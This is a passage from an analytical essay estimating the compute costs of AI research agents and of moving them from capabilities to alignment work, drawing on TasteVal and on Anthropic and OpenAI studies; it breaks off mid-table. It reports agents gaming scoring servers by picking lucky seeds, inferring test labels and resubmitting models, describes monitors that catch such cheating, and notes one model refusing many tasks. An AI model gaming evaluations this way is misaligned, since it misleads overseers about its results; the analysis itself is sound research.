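The results of the two tests are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.59 on TasteVal, so it was less efficient than an expert even on the easier kind of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test Fable 5 because it refused too many of the tasks. They also found no inventions in the 540 official model submissions they classified, or in the experts' own. An agent can be very good at finding the best version of a known approach, and save a lot of compute by doing so, without being able to invent a new one. Two newer models had probably seen the human method for Epoch AI's problem in training, but neither fully matched its result.

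### Good judgement makes an agent cheaper to run and dearer to move

If an agent's choices save experiment compute, its net cost is what it uses minus what it saves. Suppose again that a project has $8,000 for experiments and $2,000 for inference, and that TasteVal's multipliers apply to it. The developer could keep the agent, or switch it off, spend the whole $10,000 on experiments and have a human expert choose them:

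| Who chooses the experiments | Experiment compute | Multiplier | What an expert would need for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $8,000 | 0.59 | $4,700 |
| Human expert | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,000 | 2.3 | $18,400 |

Ignoring the expert's salary, the agent is worth its inference cost if its multiplier is above 1.25. Ruthenis's suggestion to leave the thinking to humans was sound on this measure for the models available at the time. o1, then one of OpenAI's best, scored 0.07. TasteVal's central estimate for Opus 5.5 is well above 1.25, although the low end of the confidence interval is just below it.

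Suppose the developer moves Opus 5.5 to alignment research and leaves the $8,000 of experiments to the expert. Capabilities research gives up only $2,000 of inference, but it also loses progress that an expert would need $10,400 of experiments to make. Moving an agent with a multiplier of 1 would take away the same $2,000 of inference without changing the value of the experiments. An agent that chooses experiments better saves more on them, so moving it costs capabilities research more.

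The developer can limit that loss by starting another copy of Opus 5.5 for $2,000. If several copies were already choosing experiments for the same budget, it may not need to, because the last copy probably added much less than the first. The full loss occurs only if the agent was the project's only good judge of experiments and the developer can't replace it, for example because the developer has capped the inference that capabilities research may use.

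## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: what an hour of safety research costs

The surplus argument also depends on how much compute an agent uses after it moves to safety work. If alignment research needs few experiments, most of the agent's experiment compute can stay with its previous work. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of Claude agents did alignment research, and both include some cost figures. The April study gives one total for agents and training together, while the August study gives an hourly rate for the agents, so the split between the two can be estimated.

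### Nine agents for $18,000

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they will sometimes misjudge the systems' answers. Researchers simulate this by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for training methods that would make the strong model better than the weak one.

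They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher.

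Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' work cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, so the human and agent efforts cost about the same. Their scores are harder to compare, because the people were tuning known methods to set a baseline, whereas the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out the test labels. Results on subjects the agents hadn't worked on are a fairer measure. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the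 gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method worked in maths but made the coding results worse.

The agents did much better when each had its own vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without one, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Some of those nine agents probably added little, even though they had chips to experiment on, because they were duplicating each other's work.

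### Ten alignment failures at $4 an hour

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

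An agent starts each round by reading a survey of earlier research and the team's results so far. It picks a method and describes it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate evaluator then tests the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and three capability benchmarks. The team stops after 48 hours, or sooner if its scores stop improving. The ten teams' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's safety score and a perfect one.

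Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference at API prices, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to devise each training method. A proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200, more than the inference for a team of five agents over 48 hours. People worked on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. If those are clock hours for the whole team, the agents had used about $128 of inference by then.

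The comparison with people is indirect, because the people wrote their proposals without seeing any results, while the agents could revise their methods after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck makes it look better than it is. The difference also looks larger when comparing averages than when comparing the best ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20 percent for six people's proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

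### One team's bill

At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours use $960 of inference. The training cost depends on how many methods a team tried. The whole study produced about 1,600 methods. Chen and colleagues show that eight of the ten teams tried between 151 and 209 each, so 150 is a reasonable, slightly low figure for one team. The exceptions were the team working on sycophancy, which tried 221, and the team working on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured), which tried 44.

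Training 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 H200-hours. But if every agent keeps its own H200 for the full 48 hours, the team occupies 240 H200-hours and uses less than a third of them for training.

Rental prices for an H200 vary widely. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists the company's own July rate as $3.49 an hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives $5.97 for one type of server. By late November the market rate was $6.88, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

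| H200 price per hour | Training, 75 hours | Experiments' share | Training, 240 hours | Experiments' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.49 (Hyperbolic) | $262 | 21% | $838 | 47% |
| $5.97 (AWS) | $448 | 32% | $1,433 | 60% |
| $6.88 (EconoTimes) | $516 | 35% | $1,651 | 63% |

If the team pays for chips only while they are training, inference makes up about two thirds of the bill or more. If it pays for them the whole time, the costs of inference and experiments are closer, and experiments cost more at all but the lowest price. Even the highest share in the table is below the 70 to 90 percent that METR found in most of its runs.

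These are shares of cost, and the shares of chip time may differ. Four dollars would rent an H200 from AWS for 40 minutes, but an hour of an agent's work probably uses less chip time than that, because the API price includes Anthropic's margin. Rental prices also include a margin, though perhaps a smaller one. If it is smaller, experiments make up a larger share of the compute than of the cost.

The April total is harder to divide between inference and training, because Wen and colleagues don't say how many chips the agents had. One H100 per agent, at the November market rate of $2.95, would cost $2,360 for 800 hours, or 13 percent of the total. Eight per agent would cost $18,880, slightly more than the total. If the April agents also used $4 of inference an hour, training accounted for about $18 of every $22, or 82 percent. They may well have used more inference, since the August agents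 started a fresh session for each method and so had less old text to reread. Either inference or training could therefore have made up most of the April cost.

### What checking adds

Chen and colleagues describe how they checked the agents' work in the August appendices but don't give the cost. Each trained model answered 700 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, which took minutes on one GPU. It also took the safety benchmarks, which have around 200 examples each. If this testing took as long as the training, it would add 75 H200-hours per team. At AWS's price, training and testing would then cost $896, nearly as much as the agents' inference.

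The capability tests needed little compute partly because they were designed to detect only large drops. A method usually passed unless a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and still passed. Detecting a drop half as large would take roughly four times as many questions.

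Most of the other checks are inference. Before training, one monitoring model checked whether each method broke the rules, and another checked whether the code matched the agent's description. Afterwards, another model searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reread the suspicious ones in full. They found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. This monitoring probably cost less than the agents did, because it is mostly reading, but it adds to the $4 an hour.

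### Does safety research need fewer experiments?

In the LessWrong discussion of April 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety research is limited more by labour than by compute. He was replying to a post that doubted companies would use human-level AI mainly for alignment, and he thought a steady 5 percent of a company's resources might be enough. He also suggested that alignment might have a solution that keeps working as models improve, whereas capabilities research has to keep finding better algorithms.

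Apart from interpretability, another commenter couldn't think of any safety experiment close in scale to training a frontier model. A further reply pointed out that Anthropic had justified building frontier models partly by saying that safety researchers need them for experiments. If Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will need more compute with each new generation of models, and the advantage Greenblatt described will shrink.

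Anthropic's studies support Greenblatt on labour. Wen and colleagues say they have many more exciting research directions than people to work on them, and the August agents could do useful work without much human guidance. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found similar results.

The evidence on experiments is weaker. None of these agents did pure theory, and all 1,601 methods in the August study were proposals for training a model. Experiments were a small part of the cost because Chen and colleagues limited each method to one chip for half an hour. In TasteVal, where agents also had one chip each, experiments made up about a third of Opus 5.5's costs, which is within the range for an August alignment team. The share was much higher for METR's agents, which had 32 chips each. The number of chips per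 agent explains these differences at least as well as the kind of research does.

### Twelve agents with eight chips each

Chen and colleagues also ran alignment agents on larger models. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, and in a separate run, twelve spent a week training one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s, and each method had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once.

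The table assumes that the agents still cost $4 an hour and held their chips the whole time. It uses AWS prices, which are $5.19 an hour for an H100.

| | Small-model team | 32-billion run | 72-billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Hours | 48 | 168 | 168 |
| Chip-hours | 240 | 16,128 | 16,128 |
| Methods submitted | about 150 | 341 | 227 |
| **Chip-hours per method** | **1.6** | **47** | **71** |
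| Agent inference | $960 | $8,064 | $8,064 |
| Experiments | $1,433 | $83,700 | $83,700 |
| **Experiments' share** | **60%** | **91%** | **91%** |

A company with a long contract would pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, the experiments in each run cost about $37,900, still 82 percent of the total. Experiments can therefore make up as large a share of the cost of alignment research on models of this size as they did in METR's speedrun.

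The table leaves out the testing, which was also much larger. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays a user trying to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. Each submission went through 548 conversations, so testing 340 versions of the smaller model took about 186,000. If the user and grader models cost only 5 cents per conversation, testing would cost about $9,300, more than the twelve agents' inference. The table also leaves out the chips used by six further workers that handled the scoring.

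Much of this compute achieved little. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method came 80 hours before the end, and the 112 submissions after it produced nothing better. The agents held 7,680 H100-hours during that time, worth about $18,000 even at the contract price, which is as much as the whole April study cost. Some submissions got higher safety scores, but all of those failed the check for refusing harmless requests. These agents were surplus despite having plenty of chips, because they couldn't find a way to improve safety further and still pass that check.

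Dean forecasts that the average research agent will have 3.3 H100-equivalents for experiments in early 2027 and 8.8 by the end of the year. An agent moved from capabilities research to one of the small-model teams would need at most one H200, which has about the same processing power as an H100, so it could leave more than two thirds of its early-2027 experiment compute behind. An agent working on the 72-billion-parameter model would need more than twice the early-2027 amount and nearly all of the year-end amount.

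### Frontier models cost more again

Small experiments save money on alignment research only if their results carry over to the models that companies release. Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the April agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4, the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. Testing this would take more experiments at production scale, where each one costs more.

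The August methods carried over better. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained, but the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. They don't give the cost, but to keep it down they let the agent change only the data, not the training method. Training on so few examples is quick even for a large model, so auditing the model after each attempt may have used a good part of the compute.

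Chen and colleagues expect that some failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. The frontier model's inference in each run would count as experiment compute, even before anyone tried a fix. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. This kind of safety research could need more experiments than capabilities research, contrary to the claim that it needs fewer.

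### How many agents could alignment use?

Cheap small-model research could still absorb some surplus agents, but perhaps not many on the same problems. In the ten main August runs, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Later gains may also matter less than they appear to from the scores. When Chen and colleagues audited four of the prompt-injection methods (defences against instructions hidden in the text a model reads), the middle-ranked one had already achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the winner.

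A developer would therefore need a steady supply of new problems with good tests, and people still do much of that work. Chen and colleagues checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. The tests also can't be too narrow. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each team with only one benchmark to improve, and together they proposed 1,188 methods. Each team raised its own score, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average to the benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

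Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, a developer that moved thousands of agents to alignment could leave many of them idle until someone designed a good evaluation, no matter how many chips it moved with them.

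## OpenAI in 2026: spending on agents, and where restricted compute went

Anthropic's two studies priced small teams of agents, each set up to work on one problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyday use of agents across a whole research organisation. It also has data on a block of accelerators that one model lost under new security rules, and on how much compute other models gained that week.

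### How much the researchers use

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents only a little. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked.

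OpenAI updated the figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the median had reached $2,400 a day and agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some people used up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran rather than what they produced, and it valued their work at list prices rather than at cost. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead reported the results as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, and more than $600 a day in computing costs for the median researcher. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug and fails still adds a full workday to the total. In October, agents finished without help 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a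 person two to four hours, so on more than half they failed or needed a person to step in.

Running time also doesn't show whether an agent is surplus or useful. A better clue is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It would have stayed flat if agents had only been waiting their turn to run a fixed number of experiments. However, OpenAI's compute also grew a lot in that time. The company doesn't report the size of the experiments either, so researchers may be running more but smaller ones.

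Agents' use of tokens for technical help and for monitoring runs rose noticeably between January and August, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. An agent that monitors a training run is useful only while there is a run to monitor. If the developer moved it to alignment research during a run, a person would have to go back to watching the run, so the agent is not spare, even though it spends most of its time waiting.

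The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That suggests agents are very valuable as a group, but the survey didn't measure the value of the last few agents a researcher starts because they are available.

### What $600 of inference costs OpenAI

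These prices include OpenAI's margin. The company doesn't disclose its internal cost, as Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers gross margins of 40 to 80 percent for Anthropic. If OpenAI's are similar, $600 of inference costs it roughly $120 to $360.

The list price of the same work can also vary widely. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 agents on his open-source project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1.3 million at list prices but would have cost about $300,000 if he had optimised the work. If all 100 agents ran around the clock, each cost $18 an hour and would have cost $4 an hour with optimisation. The $4 figure happens to match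 the one Chen and colleagues gave for Anthropic's alignment agents.

OpenAI's researchers seem to run more expensive agents than either. The comparison depends on average use per researcher, but OpenAI gives only the median, $600 a day, and the 90th percentile, $7,000 a day. The average must be at least $940 a day, because the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $700 to it and the next four tenths contribute at least $240. The real average is probably well above that. If use follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few people use far more than the rest, the average is about $3,800 a day.

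Three workdays of running time are about 25 agent-hours, so each agent-hour costs between $38 and $150 at API prices. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, the top of that range. The agents may be using larger models or faster settings, or each may be writing much more text per hour.

OpenAI rents almost all its chips, reportedly mostly on long contracts, so switching an agent on or off hardly changes its bill while a contract lasts. Using the chip still has an opportunity cost, which could be higher or lower than either the API price or the rent if the chip would otherwise have run an experiment.

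### What share of research compute is that?

Calculating the share that goes to agents requires OpenAI's spending on research compute and the number of people in its research organisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and that in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. If the split is the same in 2026, research compute costs about $68 million a day.

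The headcount is the missing piece. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, but doesn't say how many there are. Nor has it published a breakdown of compute by use, as Anthropic did for one week in July. The most that these figures support is a share for every 1,000 researchers:

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
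| Average use per researcher per day, at API prices | $940 to $3,800 | $3,800 to $15,000 |
| Share of research compute, at API prices | 1.4% to 5.5% | 5.5% to 22% |
| Share if the margin is 60 percent | 0.5% to 2.2% | 2.2% to 8.8% |

The October column assumes that the average quadrupled, as the median did. The bottom row is the one to compare with Dean's forecast that agents would use 4 percent of all compute in 2026, or between 5 and 6 percent of the compute not used for customers. With 1,000 researchers, OpenAI's share would have been below that range in August and possibly above it in October. With 3,000, the October share would have been between 7 and 26 percent.

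Dean's figure for experiments looks less plausible. Dean gave them 4 percent of compute in 2024 and training runs 40 percent. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers. The two sources may distinguish experiments from training runs differently. But if at least half of OpenAI's research compute still goes to experiments, and agents take 2.2 percent, switching off every agent would give experiments at most 4.4 percent more compute. On Dean's numbers for 2026, it would have given them two thirds more. Ruthenis's worry that agents would crowd out experiments therefore looks less serious at OpenAI than in the forecast, at least until agents take a much larger share.

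### Why the doubling has to stop

They may do so soon. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson and Yafah Edelman found that researchers' use, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. They used breakpoint fits, which divide a series into periods and estimate a growth rate for each, so the monthly doubling describes only the latest period. They published in early October, and OpenAI's November update is consistent with their finding. It shows a rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which is two doublings in about two months.

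Some of the growth in spending may come from a change of model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $150 to $165 a day into July, followed by a steep climb to $600. He guessed that researchers had gained access to Astra, the company's next flagship model. Between mid-August and October, average running time less than doubled while the median bill quadrupled. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but it suggests that an hour of an agent's work became more expensive. A higher price per token would raise the bill without using more chips.

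A new price list can't explain all of the increase, though. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) counts tokens instead of dollars, and the median user in its research department produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That output doubled about every five weeks, and most of the growth came before the increase Willison noticed.

Suppose agents use 1 percent of research compute and their use doubles every month. If capacity and efficiency stay the same, they will use 8 percent after three months and pass 12 percent after 3.6 months. They would need all the research compute before the end of the seventh month.

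Buying more chips hardly delays the limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, whereas agent use that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. Chips are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that agentic inference capacity, the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do, grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew that fast, agents would go from using 1 percent of it to 12 percent in 4.4 months instead of 3.6. A model that needed half the compute for the same work would delay the limit by one more month.

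Researchers' attention could limit the use of agents before compute does. Over the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. If running time also doubled every month, it would rise from 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day to about 365 in six months. Unless the agents needed much less supervision, nobody would have time to read what many of them were working on.

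The larger the agents' share of research compute, the more compute a developer shifts by moving some of them to alignment. Moving half of them shifts 0.5 percent of research compute when their share is 1 percent, and 6 percent when it is 12 percent.

### One week in August

Usually, one can only guess whether those chips would otherwise do something useful for capabilities. OpenAI's September account describes a case in which researchers could no longer use part of their compute for one purpose but could use it for others.

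In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it restricted Astra to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

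OpenAI doesn't give the number of GPUs, but these percentages are enough to work out how they were divided. If *a* is Astra's share before the restriction, the other models' gain has to equal 85 percent of Astra's loss:

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

This gives *a* = 0.255, so Astra had about a quarter of the compute:

| Share of the original total | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
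| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% | +12.8 |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% | −2.3 |

Astra lost 15 percent of the total, but the total fell by only about 2 percent. That 2 percent may not have been idle, because teams could have used it for work outside the analysis, such as pre-training or running agents. OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls, and says its researchers described finding other uses for the chips.

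The 85 percent is an uncertain measure of how much compute researchers redirected. In late July, OpenAI shut down part of the system used for training and brought it back with new restrictions, which sharply reduced reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows. Some of the other models' gain in August could be recovery that would have happened without any restriction on Astra. The data cover only one week, and there is no comparison case without the new rule.

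GPU allocation also doesn't measure research progress. Before August 7, researchers could have used those GPUs for other models but used them for Astra, presumably because they thought Astra was the better use. If an hour of the replacement work was worth half as much to OpenAI as an hour on Astra, the company lost nearly 9 percent of the value of this research, not 2 percent, but it lost little if the other projects were nearly as good.

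The lost work may not have been capabilities research. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments were used to test OpenAI's safety and security improvements. If that was still true in the last week, at least an eighth of all the compute in the analysis was going to such tests when the restriction began, and part of Astra's fall might be due only to the tests finishing. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the other models' work was for safety, so compute could have shifted away from safety work that week, towards it, or neither.

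The week is indirect evidence that the chips running surplus agents would be useful elsewhere. OpenAI's teams appear to have had other uses ready within days of losing one use for part of their compute. A developer that switched off some agents might well find other uses for the chips just as quickly. But all the compute in OpenAI's analysis went to training both before and after the restriction. Teams moved it from one model to another, which can be as simple as starting a different job on the same machines. Moving chips from agents to experiments is a bigger change, though perhaps not a huge one for reinforcement learning, which also needs a lot of inference to generate the model's attempts.

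### Chips that are hard to redirect

The surplus argument is strongest for compute that the developer can't redirect to research. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which by Epoch AI's high estimate takes up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI may not control these chips, in which case it couldn't use them for research, and an agent running on them wouldn't take compute from its experiments. But OpenAI presumably couldn't run its own agents there either, except by paying Microsoft as a customer would, and Microsoft can sell idle time to someone else.

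Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute its cloud partners use to serve its models. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. If some of that capacity is idle and Anthropic can still send requests to it, Anthropic could run agents there at almost no extra cost.

Security rules can divide up a fleet of chips in the same way. After August 7, Astra could run only in the more secure environments, so an agent that used Astra would presumably have competed with Astra's training for chips there, and neither could have used chips elsewhere. The same rules can also increase the compute each agent needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* includes wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write down, and using a model to read what every agent writes takes additional inference compute.

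The chip's design also matters, because an inference chip like the one in Dean's forecast can run experiments but may waste much of the bandwidth that makes it good for agents. Real chips are moving in this direction. The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations per second, grew only 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent can therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If OpenAI's chips improved at the same rate, an agent doing the same work with the same model takes a little over half as much compute from experiments as it did a year earlier, whether or not the agent is surplus.

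Computing capacity that serves customers at busy times and sits idle at quiet ones is probably the best candidate for running agents for free. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them served customers, that would be about 870,000. If a tenth of those were idle on average because OpenAI needs them only at the busiest hours, the idle ones could run about 67,000 agents, at Dean's 1.3 H100-equivalents per agent.

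An agent suits this capacity better than a large training run does, because the developer can save the agent's notes and stop it when customers return, whereas a large run may lose hours of work each time it moves. Small experiments could also use the quiet hours, as Prime Intellect's 10,000 short training runs did, and the developer could offer customers a discount to shift work into those hours. Running agents is the best use of the chips only once those other uses run out.

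Even then, these chips could run capabilities agents instead of alignment agents. Using them for alignment takes little away from capabilities research only if it would not have needed those extra agents. The alignment agents could read, write proofs or search transcripts for misbehaviour overnight, but any large experiment they proposed would still have to wait for the other chips.

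## Anthropic's compute figures for one week in July 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. It also gave a figure of about 12 percent for AI-driven research, which AI carries out itself, but news reports disagree about what that is a percentage of. OpenAI's figures cover what its researchers spend on agents, but not the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

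The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research AI does and how well people can oversee its agents. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor numbers like these, but the July figures are self-reported.

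### What the 12 percent measures

A Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, says that safety work used 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. On this reading, safety's share of AI-driven research compute is twice its 6 percent share of research compute overall. The Chinese technology site IT之家 interprets the figure the same way in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than five weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reported that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute.

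KSL's reading is more likely to be right. Both KSL and IT之家 report Anthropic's warning that its compute figures are conservative, because work that helps safety and capabilities equally counts as capabilities work. Counting this way would make both percentages too low if both measure safety's share, but it would not affect the total size of AI-driven research.

KSL's reading leaves that size open, but the two percentages together put a limit on it. If *d* is AI-driven research's share of research compute, the safety work within it takes 0.12 × *d*, which can't be more than the 6 percent that safety gets in total:

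0.12 × *d* ≤ 0.06, so *d* ≤ 0.5

AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, or up to 57 percent allowing for rounding in the figures. Its share was that high only if AI carried out all of the safety work.

Safety work and AI-driven research can overlap, since an alignment experiment run by an agent counts as both. EconoTimes reads the figures as allowing any overlap from zero to the full 6 percent, so adding 12 and 6 percent to get 18 percent might count some compute twice.

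None of the three news reports specifies whether AI-driven research means only the agents' inference or also the experiments they launch. Reuters' phrase, research carried out by AI itself, fits the broader meaning better, but that is weak evidence. If EconoTimes is right that the 12 percent includes experiments, and they take 70 to 90 percent of the total, as they did in most of METR's runs, the agents' own inference is only 1.2 to 3.6 percent of research compute. If the 12 percent is all inference, Anthropic's agents already use more than Dean forecast for early 2027, which was 6 percent of all compute, or about 7.5 percent of the compute not serving customers.

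### What counts as safety work

The rule about mixed work could greatly change the 6 percent figure. Suppose an agent repairs a training task that models have learned to cheat on. The repair makes the next model both more honest and more useful, so Anthropic might well count it as capabilities work. If a tenth of research compute went to work like this, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent, even though the work itself would be the same.

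According to IT之家, the figure also leaves out compute for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. It therefore covers safety research rather than all the compute Anthropic uses for safety. It isn't clear whether the figure includes compute for the models that check the actions of Anthropic's own agents.

Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't reflect the whole effort. That is plausible for a team that designs tests or reads transcripts, but less plausible for work like Anthropic's own week-long alignment runs on larger models, where experiments accounted for most of the cost. The share also depends on how much frontier training is included in the total. If one large training run took half of all research compute that week, safety's 6 percent would be 12 percent of the rest.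 The published share could change considerably if such a run started or finished a few days later, and we can't tell from a single week's figures whether that happened.

Dean guessed that from 2026 on, alignment would get 3 percent of a developer's internal compute, excluding large training runs. Anthropic's share is twice that. If Anthropic's total includes large training runs, excluding them would make the difference larger.

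### Thirty thousand agents

KSL reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

If all those decisions concerned the same 30,000 agents, each agent took about 1,100 actions a day, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, the agents don't seem to spend most of their time waiting for chips, though the count includes any repeated checks on whether a training run has finished.

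Anthropic also estimated how much of its research Claude does, using a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from 1 percent in March, where leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and was fully autonomous on none of it. An obvious weakness is that one Claude model graded another's contribution, though it is hard to tell which way this would bias the result.

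The 26 percent is the share of work that Claude leads, which may differ from the share of compute that work uses. Claude could lead a lot of coding that uses few chips but little of the planning for the largest training runs. If the work it leads used compute in proportion, and if that work is what Anthropic means by AI-driven research, then AI-driven research would take 26 percent of research compute, well under the limit of about half.

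### Moving half the agents to safety

Suppose Anthropic moves half of the AI-driven capabilities research to safety, along with all the compute that the category includes. The table shows how this changes safety's share of research compute, which starts at 6 percent. The last column gives the reduction in capabilities compute, which starts at 94 percent.

| Reading of the 12 percent | AI-driven research | Safety work within it | Compute moved | Safety's share afterwards | Cut in capabilities compute |
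|---|---|---|---|---|---|
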